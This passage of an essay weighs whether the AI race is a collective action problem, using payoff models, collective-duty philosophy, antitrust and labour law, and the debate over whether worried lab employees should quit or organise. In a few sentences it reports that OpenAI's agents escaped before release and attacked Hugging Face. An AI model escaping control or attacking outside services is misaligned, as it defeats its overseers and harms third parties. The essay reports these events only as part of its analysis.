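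## Is the race a collective action problem, and does that excuse anyone?

Leaders of frontier companies who admit that AI could kill everyone usually say they carry on because someone worse would win if they stopped. This excuse assumes that superintelligence would arrive anyway, so stopping wouldn't remove the danger, and that it would arrive in worse hands, so stopping would increase the danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relies on both claims when he warns that not building AI may leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

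Fishing crews who share a bay can get into a similar position. Each crew expects the others to catch any fish it leaves, so every crew takes as many as it can, and soon there are none. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and the result is worse for all. But in some races, every party would gladly stop if the others did. A simple model can help show which kind of race the AI companies are in.

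### A race between two companies

Imagine two companies that can each race towards superintelligence or hold back. All the figures here are invented for illustration. Each company values survival at 100 and extinction at 0. The risk of extinction is zero if both hold back, 10% if one races and 20% if both do. A company that races alone gains an advantage worth *g*, and its rival loses *l*. If both race, each gains *g*/2. Gains and losses matter only to survivors, so we multiply each total by the chance of survival:

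- If both hold back, each gets 100.
- A company that races alone gets 0.9 × (100 + *g*).
- A company that holds back while its rival races gets 0.9 × (100 − *l*).
- If both race, each gets 0.8 × (100 + *g*/2).

| Gain and loss | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 30, *l* = 20 | 100 | 117 | 72 | 92 | Prisoner's dilemma |
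| *g* = 5, *l* = 20 | 100 | 94.5 | 72 | 82 | Assurance game |
| *g* = 5, *l* = 5 | 100 | 94.5 | 85.5 | 82 | Holding back is always better |

In the top row, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 117 instead of 100 if the rival holds back, and 92 instead of 72 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 92 each, although each would have got 100 if both had held back.

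In the middle row, the gain from racing alone is too small to justify the risk, so each company prefers to hold back if the other does. But a company that expects its rival to race will race too, because it would get 82 by racing and only 72 by holding back. Both could race out of fear, even though neither wanted to. In the bottom row, a company loses so little by falling behind that it should hold back even if its rival races, so it can't use the race as an excuse.

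The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company would break an agreement even if it were certain that its rival would keep it, so racing has to carry a penalty. With these figures, a penalty of more than 25 would be enough. In the assurance game, a company only needs enough confidence in its rival. It should hold back if it is at least 65% sure that the rival will too, or about 87% sure if falling behind would mean a loss of 50 instead of 20. Builders who truly fear the risk may therefore need trust and verification more than punishment.

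The real race may not be "the classic prisoner's dilemma", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it. In this model, racing alone is worthwhile only if the gain is worth more than about a ninth of the value of survival. An executive who expects to die with everyone else might not value a lead over a competitor that highly, though she might if she thinks the winner will shape the whole future.

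An executive who thinks the danger is slight is much easier to tempt into racing. If she believes that a lone racer creates only a 1% risk, she will race for any gain above about 1. Verification wouldn't reassure a worried company about her, because inspectors would only confirm that she was racing. So penalties or laws may still be necessary for companies whose leaders don't believe in the danger.

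The model leaves out people who don't work for either company. If they get no share of the gain, they end up with 80 when both companies race. With a gain of 60, each company would get 104 if both raced and 100 if both held back, while everyone else would still face a 20% risk of death from the race. The companies would then have no collective action problem and would simply be endangering other people for profit.

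Even a real prisoner's dilemma only explains why someone acts as she does and doesn't excuse her. Suppose two haulage firms both make their drivers skip rest breaks because each would lose customers if it were slower than the other. If an exhausted driver hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can blame the driver's employer as much as if it had no competitor. Criminal law excuses some people who act under duress, but generally only if someone threatened them with violence, and losing customers doesn't count. AI companies have a better excuse if they race to protect the world from a worse competitor rather than to protect their profits.

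### When each company thinks it is the responsible one

In the model, *l* can include whatever a company believes the world would lose if its rival won. If *l* is 5 for both companies, both will hold back. But if each comes to believe that the other can't be trusted with superintelligence, *l* might rise to 20, and each will then race if it expects the other to. Such a race can start without either company becoming greedier, because each wants to protect the world from the other.

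Shaya Zarkesh thinks that something similar happened at Anthropic. He joined in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), an open letter, on 26 November 2026. In it, he accepts that the company began with a sincere belief that the world would be better off if people who understood the risks were building AI. But anyone who believes that has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make the company fall behind. He says that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see advancing it as desirable.

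This is a former employee's view of his colleagues' motives, but other evidence supports it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a critic's complaints about the company, including its decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risks, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied by listing costly decisions, such as delaying the release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Thezvi agrees that they were costly but thinks the company had little alternative in several cases.

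Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's plan as a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes others to copy them. He denies that the plan was ever to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He also admits that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

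If that is right, Anthropic pushes its rivals both to be more careful and to hurry. Thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Zarkesh thinks a good example has little effect on companies that don't trust Anthropic or talk to it, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

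"Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how mistrust affects a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be harmless if it wins. Safety takes effort that could have gone into speed, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

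Each team also has a level of "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At 0, it is as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself. At 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as the destruction of the world. When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's best level of safety is

*s* = Δ / *e*

where Δ is the size of its lead and *e* is the level of enmity, up to a maximum safety level of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.2, the winner can be perfectly safe. If enmity rises to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

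Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger can also increase when there are more teams and, more surprisingly, when teams have more information. A team that knows how close its rivals are may cut its precautions to stay ahead of them. This makes some kinds of openness risky, but it isn't an argument against inspectors who check whether a company is keeping its promises. Their model also assumes that a safer team is always slower. If customers and recruits reward safety strongly enough, as Amodei believes, the trade-off is less severe.

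### The unilateralist's curse

Somebody might build a dangerous system even if nobody were competing. "The Unilateralist's Curse", a 2016 paper by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes this problem. Suppose that ten companies could each build a system that nobody ought to build, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The most optimistic company can go ahead even if the other nine rightly decline, so the chance that at least one builds the system is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

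If at least six of the ten had to agree, the chance of a mistake would fall to about one in 6,800. Real companies are less independent than this, because they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 10% under either rule.

The unilateralist's curse supports part of the race excuse, since someone may well go ahead even if most companies are sensible. But a company that uses the excuse should also ask whether it is the one being too optimistic. If its competitors have seen the same evidence and decided to wait, it has reason to doubt its own judgement.

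### When do groups manage to cooperate?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to get what all their members want, because each member hopes to benefit without contributing. Small groups do better because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice if she doesn't contribute. Olson thought that large groups usually need either compulsion or "selective incentives", rewards that only contributors receive, such as the cheap insurance that some trade unions offer their members.

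Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so on Olson's account they have a better chance of cooperating than a billion ChatGPT users would. But outsiders can join the race, and if the leading companies slow down, a smaller one has more reason to try to catch up. A government could use selective incentives to discourage this, for example by awarding contracts only to companies that admit inspectors.

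Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in 2009 for her work on the subject, studied communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed during the winter. Anyone could easily check this by counting a neighbour's cows.

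In the communities that lasted, everyone knew who belonged, the members helped write the rules, and the people who checked for cheating answered to the members. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. The government respected each community's right to make its own rules.

AI companies can copy some parts of this more easily than others. Outside evaluators could check compliance, and the companies can help write the rules. But it is unclear who belongs to the group, since new competitors can appear in several countries. Törbel's farmers could also recover from a summer of overgrazing, whereas small initial penalties are dangerous if the first serious offence could cause human extinction.

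### What people owe when nobody can succeed alone

A company that can't stop the race by itself has no duty to do so, but it may still have a duty to help organise a joint effort. The philosopher Virginia Held considered this question in a 1970 paper about groups with no organisation. If a man attacks another passenger in a train carriage, and several strangers could easily overpower him together, Held thought they could be morally responsible as a group for sitting still, because it should be obvious to them what to do.

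Sometimes it isn't obvious what a group should do. Passers-by may find a man trapped in a collapsed building and disagree about how to free him until it is too late. Held argued that we can blame them for not organizing themselves into a group that could decide, even if we can't blame them for not choosing a particular method. Frontier companies are far better placed to organize than these strangers, because their leaders know one another, employ lawyers and lobbyists, and can get a meeting with the president.

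Stephanie Collins and Anne Schwenkenbecher disagree about who has the duty in such cases. Suppose some people on a beach can save a drowning swimmer only by launching a heavy boat together. Collins argues that an unorganised crowd can't have a duty, because it isn't an agent, but that each person has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Schwenkenbecher thinks the people on the beach can already share a duty to rescue the swimmer, if each can see that they could do it together.

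On either view, "I couldn't launch the boat alone" is a good excuse for someone who called to the others, ran to the boat and found that nobody followed, but a poor one for someone who never called. For AI companies, calling to the others would include proposing terms that a rival could accept, letting outsiders check whether they keep to them, and supporting laws that would bind everyone. It might also include slowing down a little to show that they are serious, even if this puts them at a disadvantage.

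This standard also deals with the problem that everyone can use the race excuse. Anthropic and OpenAI can point to each other and to China, where developers can point back at America. If the excuse fully cleared each of them, nobody would be responsible for a disaster that they could have prevented together.

### The letter and the essay

In July, employees of frontier companies appealed to others in the race in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They asked only for the means to slow down together later, as people in an assurance game would.

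Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early count by Andrew Trask, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and Google DeepMind. These shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, while SpaceX was conspicuously absent.

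ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, said the letter "helps establish common knowledge". Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two companies may both privately want to slow down and still race, because neither knows what the other wants. A public letter with famous signatures makes this less likely. Nate Soares thought the letter played down the danger. He said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the bridge would be closed immediately.

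In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. He seems to describe the preferences in an assurance game, though the economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that such statements may prove little. In the middle row of the table, a company that plans to race gets 94.5 if its rival holds back and 82 if its rival races too, so it wants its rival to expect it to hold back even when it won't.

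Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, which is good evidence that a company's example can influence a rival. Elon Musk also praised the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about systems that escape before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

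Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning and about to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead can gain from a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind it. That is a reason for someone other than the leading company to set the terms, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

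It is also unclear how much of Amodei's own case depends on the race. In his November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. The last two reasons would still apply if every company and country agreed to stop. Thezvi has asked him whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, he can't fully justify Anthropic's work by saying that others won't stop.

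### Would an agreement be illegal?

The companies fear that agreeing to slow down could break antitrust law, according to two people who spoke to The New York Times. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, mentioned the same problem. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without the government's help.

This fear is reasonable. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and that can include an agreement to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled. Good intentions may not help. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the defence that competition itself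 was unsafe.

But antitrust law still leaves the companies options. Each can slow down by itself, publish its safety rules and let outside evaluators test its models. Companies can also lobby together for a law that limits all of them, because the courts protect joint appeals to the government, and they can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. So a company can blame antitrust law for the lack of a private agreement, but not for its own failure to seek a lawful one. Anthropic has at least said it wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable way" of pacing releases.

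Officials can also slow the companies directly. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took two of Anthropic's models out of use for several weeks, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures affected finished models, not training, but they show that a company can sometimes wait without its rivals agreeing to do the same.

### Competition with China

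American companies say that if they all slow down, China might overtake them. Axios reports that Chinese models anyone can download are closing the gap. But Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is too far behind for a slower pace to threaten the American lead, and Thezvi also thinks the lead is large.

If the American companies are a year ahead of China, they could spend six months on safety and still be in front, but they couldn't if they are only three weeks ahead. Even a narrow lead over China, though, doesn't explain why they must race one another, unless each needs pressure from the others to keep up its speed.

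Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September essay. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei supports export controls meant to keep advanced chips from China, so the newspaper's distrust is understandable. The two countries have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step towards cooperation.

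Down To Earth mentions the fear that someone would secretly break even a mutual agreement, and suggests nuclear treaties as a model. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Neither government had to trust the other, because its inspectors could check what left the factory. A training run is harder to inspect than a missile, since the same chips can also be used to answer customers' questions. But it needs so many chips that the building holding them is hard to hide.

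### What the companies have agreed since October

By early December 2026, the main companies didn't appear to have made a binding agreement to slow training together. They had taken several separate steps, and thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that some "joint guardrails" were on the way.

Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi says that neither it nor OpenAI has given them the full access an employee has, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect. That is understandable, but inspectors who don't see enough can't give rivals a reason to trust one another.

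In November OpenAI published figures for how the perplexity of its models had changed over time, and proposed using this as a measure of pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. If every company published such figures, each could see whether another was speeding up. But "Racing to the Precipice" suggests that companies may cut more corners when they know exactly how close their rivals are. Publishing the figures would be safest under an agreement that limits how companies use them.

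On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of capabilities engineers had already moved to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continue and will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

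A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits might make the end of the race safer, but two companies that accepted them could still hurry to reach them.

Amodei also proposed a federal law that would require embedded evaluators, independent testing and limits on the speed of AI development. He argued that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. By the standard Held and Collins suggest, supporting a law that would bind his own company counts strongly in his favour. The delay counts too, because Anthropic acted alone and gave something up to do it. But the delay also weakens the claim that no company can realistically slow down by itself. If a six-week delay didn't let someone worse win the race, Anthropic needs to explain how it knows that a six-month delay would.

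## Should a worried employee quit, stay or organise?

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them stay and complain for longer before leaving.

Quitting can weaken the pressure for change inside a company. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children, so the school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. A frontier AI company could lose its most worried researchers in the same way. But managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, so employees' objections are weak without any threat of quitting.

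Hirschman saw that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose products affect everyone. A researcher who resigns from a frontier company remains in as much danger from its models. Hirschman thought this could be a good reason to stay, but also a tempting excuse, because the worse an organisation behaves, the more important it seems to have a decent person inside. His example was the Johnson administration, where officials who doubted the Vietnam War seldom resigned. When one of them, Bill Moyers, came to a meeting, the president greeted him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone expected Moyers to object, so they could easily discount what he said.

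### Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

The usual precedent for quitting is Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos. In a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", he explained that he had joined because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb and thought only an Allied bomb could deter him. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. At the end of that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its own bomb project, which removed his reason for being there.

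When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, he agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues. Security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, although he could show that some of their evidence was false. His colleagues heard instead that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. Because they didn't know his reasons, they couldn't follow his example, and there is no sign that his departure delayed the bomb.

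His influence came later. He moved into medical physics, joined Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein in signing a 1955 manifesto against nuclear war, and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Leaving freed him to do this work, but he needed an organisation and many years to achieve anything.

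The scientists who stayed and objected in 1945 did no better at the time. Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first announcing terms and giving Japan a chance to surrender. Truman had not seen the petition when the United States bombed Hiroshima. After the war, the scientists formed associations and lobbied Congress, helping to put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946.

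Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb depended on a fact that could change, and when it changed he left. An AI researcher can copy this by writing down, before she starts, what would make her resign. Otherwise she may find new reasons to stay as the old ones fail, especially once she has shares and friends at the company.

### The dispute over SURA

In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published the essay "Against SURA". SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that companies, employees and countries that fear AI must stop building it even if nobody else does. On this view, employees should resign "regardless of whether they're in capabilities or alignment roles", and even if their company is better than its competitors.

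Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a long reply to the essay. In his summary, Alexander sorts strategies into two groups. Plan A is to work for a global pause in AI development, and Plan C covers everything else. Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it probably won't happen, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival depends on how well companies carry out Plan C.

In Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously build as large a lead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerous, they stop and use the lead to make it safe, then release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. The plan needs worried people in the right jobs at the right time. If they have all resigned, colleagues who care less about the danger will decide when to stop, and may not stop at all. People on internet forums who share Alexander's view have argued that a partial exodus might slow the field by 1%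 while reducing its awareness of the danger by 10%. These figures are guesses, but they illustrate why he thinks resignations could backfire.

Thezvi agrees that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's hope therefore lies in Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He thinks the world as a whole should pursue a pause while preparing for failing to get one, but it isn't obvious to him that every person has to do both. He expects reasonable forms of SURA to improve the odds even under Plan C, and considers it obvious that public resignations help raise the alarm. He also thinks a person needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. He is not a strict believer in moral rules and allows that someone might have such a reason, but he says they shouldn't pretend the work is innocent.

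The two also differ on how safe Plan C could be. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and says a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander says he got his figure by starting from 25% and roughly halving it, because a really good plan is much better than what he expects to happen. The 90% therefore follows from his general optimism and isn't independent evidence for the plan. Thezvi describes ways the plan could fail even if alignment is solvable. For example, companies could do the necessary work badly, or succeed and then have no good plan for what to do with the AI.

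Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects on different grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He calls Plan C "basically the exact same thing" as the cruder view that America should build powerful AI first because Americans are the good guys. He also quotes Alexander's earlier writing, which recommended methods that work better for people who are right, such as honest argument, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing is a method of the second kind, since a reckless company that sincerely thinks it is careful will race just as hard.

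Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's answer at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment, though he accepts that those companies might fail to agree on one. So he doesn't simply favour racing, but his answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because a company that prefers a mutual pause and expects none will still behave like any other company in the race.

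Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) points out that a company could announce that it has stopped capabilities research, move its researchers to alignment and product work, and start again if other companies don't follow. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its worried staff, so Alexander's fear about who would be left at the company doesn't apply.

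Anthropic has done a small version of this by delaying its next flagship model. Besides moving engineers to safety, the company says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, according to UA.News. But the delay doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so it won't show whether an offer like the one Irving describes would be accepted.

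The blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander that if the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and take more risks, because only a company with a lead can afford expensive precautions. But he doesn't share Alexander's fears, and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. If he is right, a researcher has less reason to resign today, and governments have more time to negotiate the pause that Alexander thinks unlikely. Mechanize sponsored Decker's post and used it to recruit software engineers. Decker says this didn't affect his views.

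### How likely is a pause?

The public evidence gives Alexander's pessimism some support. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, points out that there were no new American laws by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's proposals as rules that giant companies could afford but start-ups couldn't.

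The companies may also want weaker regulation than their public statements suggest. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating. To halt a training run, the Commerce Secretary would have to prove to one particular court in Washington that there was an imminent risk, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would be enough. If his reading is right, Amodei deserves less credit for supporting a law that would bind his own company.

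But a pause is no longer a fringe idea. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Ya Libnan reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. None of this makes a binding agreement likely soon, but it suggests that the chance of one depends partly on what staff do.

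### What would settle the disagreement?

Some simple algebra can separate the factual questions from the moral one. Let *q* be the chance of a negotiated pause, *A* the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and *C* the chance that it survives if there isn't. Suppose a wave of resignations raises *q* by *d* but lowers *C* by *h*, because fewer careful people remain inside. The resignations make survival more likely if

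*d* × (*A* − *C*) > (1 − *q* − *d*) × *h*

Suppose, for illustration, that resignations raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 11%, and that humanity would have a 95% chance of surviving with a pause. If *C*, the chance of surviving without one, is 75%, which is roughly what Alexander's estimate implies, the resignations help unless they reduce *C* by more than about 0.22 percentage points. If *C* is only 10%, as a pessimist like Yudkowsky might say, they help unless they reduce it by nearly one percentage point. The pessimist can therefore accept about four times as much damage to safety inside the companies, and she also thinks the companies have less safety to lose.

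Much of the dispute is therefore about *C*, the chance of surviving without a pause. Better evidence about alignment would change views on both sides, for instance if researchers could show that today's methods still work on systems much more capable than their supervisors.

Knowing what happens after people leave would also help. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other, and the company dissolved the team. That supports Alexander's fear. But Leike soon joined Anthropic to lead similar work, so Anthropic gained some of the expertise that OpenAI lost. The value of *h* could even be negative if departures slow the race more than they weaken safety teams.

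The effect on *q* is harder to measure. Amodei published his first essay four days after Coxon's thread, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and staff had already signed their letter, so nobody can say how much one resignation contributed. The resignation did lead colleagues to speak. A forum post, *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, suggests that this was especially useful at Anthropic, because outsiders know little about what its employees think.

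Evidence cannot settle whether it is morally permissible for someone to help build a system that might kill everyone if their help makes that outcome slightly less likely. Carlsmith thinks it is permissible for some people, and joined Anthropic. Someone who thinks it is never permissible should resign, whatever the values of *q* and *C*.

### What former employees report

When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He had been in charge of the work and had raised his concerns at a high level, so a junior researcher can't assume that speaking up would work better for her. Zarkesh met a different obstacle at Anthropic, where even people who sincerely cared about safety felt that the company had to stay ahead.

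Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company's exit papers barred departing staff from ever criticising it, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. When journalists reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not enforce them. His refusal therefore reduced the financial risk of speaking out for everyone who left after him.

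Anthropic said in a statement on the LessWrong page *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that it had never threatened people's shares in this way, but its standard severance agreements did include promises not to disparage the company. It said it was removing these terms and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns.

Leaving also gives people more freedom to speak in other ways. Current staff can often post alarming opinions on social media without trouble, but they usually need permission to give interviews, and a company's press office may insist on the right to edit a podcast. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on readiness for powerful AI, said he left in 2024 partly to publish more freely.

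Former employees' testimony is valuable but one-sided. People whose objections failed are the most likely to leave and describe the failure. A researcher who persuaded her managers to delay a release probably still works there, and her contract may forbid her to talk about it. Former employees can therefore show that internal objections sometimes fail, but not how often.

### The case for organising

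Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Axios first reported this shortly before Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay. Amodei didn't attribute the delay to pressure from staff, but managers who need these employees have reason to take their views seriously.

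Alexander wants employees to use this power deliberately. In a later post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he recommends that people who stay form something like a union. He doesn't expect anyone to hold the formal election that a union must win before it can force a company to bargain. Two researchers could start an "OpenAI Research Council" and make demands without one. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees and is looking into ways to do more.

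His main argument is that top AI researchers are hard to replace. A café chain that illegally fires its organisers can find other staff, but a frontier company can't quickly replace a dozen leading researchers. OpenAI's staff showed their leverage in November 2023, when their threat to leave together brought Altman back within days. But they were defending their chief executive, and may find it harder to agree to oppose him.

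A staff organisation could ask for independent evaluators by a fixed date, or for figures on how much computing power goes to safety. It could also make a company's promises more believable, because someone inside would be watching for broken ones. Alexander thinks this would help even executives who mean what they say.

Alexander also suggests that staff at different companies could make agreements that their employers can't. His example is an agreement not to build looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. More of their reasoning happens in numbers that people can't read, so they are harder to supervise. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build one before Anthropic did, OpenAI's organisers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to strike if Anthropic tried. Neither company would then have to fear that the other would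 build one first. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still do so, but the agreement might give governments something to copy.

Organised pressure from Google's staff has had mixed results. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other firms took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. To achieve more, AI researchers would need either to organise with staff at the main competitors from the start or to win rules that bind those companies.

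### Does the law protect organisers?

Alexander's account of American labour law is broadly right but too encouraging in several places. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld the reinstatement of seven non-union machine-shop workers in Baltimore who had walked out because their shop was freezing.

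But the Act doesn't cover supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. A senior researcher who assigns work to a team may count as one, so the Act may not protect the people a company would most fear losing. The Act also forbids employers from dominating or financing a labour organisation, so a research council that managers set up to discuss working conditions might be illegal.

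Alexander accepts that the law mainly protects protests about working conditions, and proposes starting with the risk that self-improving AI will take researchers' own jobs. In 1953 the Supreme Court sided with a broadcaster that had fired technicians for handing out leaflets attacking its programmes, because the leaflets didn't mention their labour dispute. Researchers who say publicly that their company's models could kill everyone, without connecting this to their working conditions, might lose protection in the same way.

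A strike over working conditions is lawful, and an employer can't fire people for taking part. It can hire permanent replacements if the strike is over pay or conditions rather than the employer's own illegal conduct. Replaced strikers remain entitled to an offer when a suitable post becomes vacant, unless they have found equivalent work, so Alexander is wrong that a company could fire them because their jobs are filled. The law also generally doesn't protect people who stay at work and refuse part of it, which is a bigger problem for his example. Researchers might be safer walking out over a looped transformer than coming to work and declining to build it.

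Alexander is right that antitrust law treats workers more leniently than companies. The Clayton Act of 1914 exempts ordinary union activity, but a union can lose the exemption if it joins with businesses to restrict competition. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out rival equipment. A deal between employees at OpenAI and Anthropic would face a similar risk if their bosses had quietly encouraged it. Alexander admits that his example may be on the border of legality, but this doesn't worry him much because he thinks a lawsuit could last until after AI has overtaken people. The same delay would hurt a researcher who was fired illegally, since by the time she won her job back, it might no longer give her any influence.

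### The three dismissals at OpenAI

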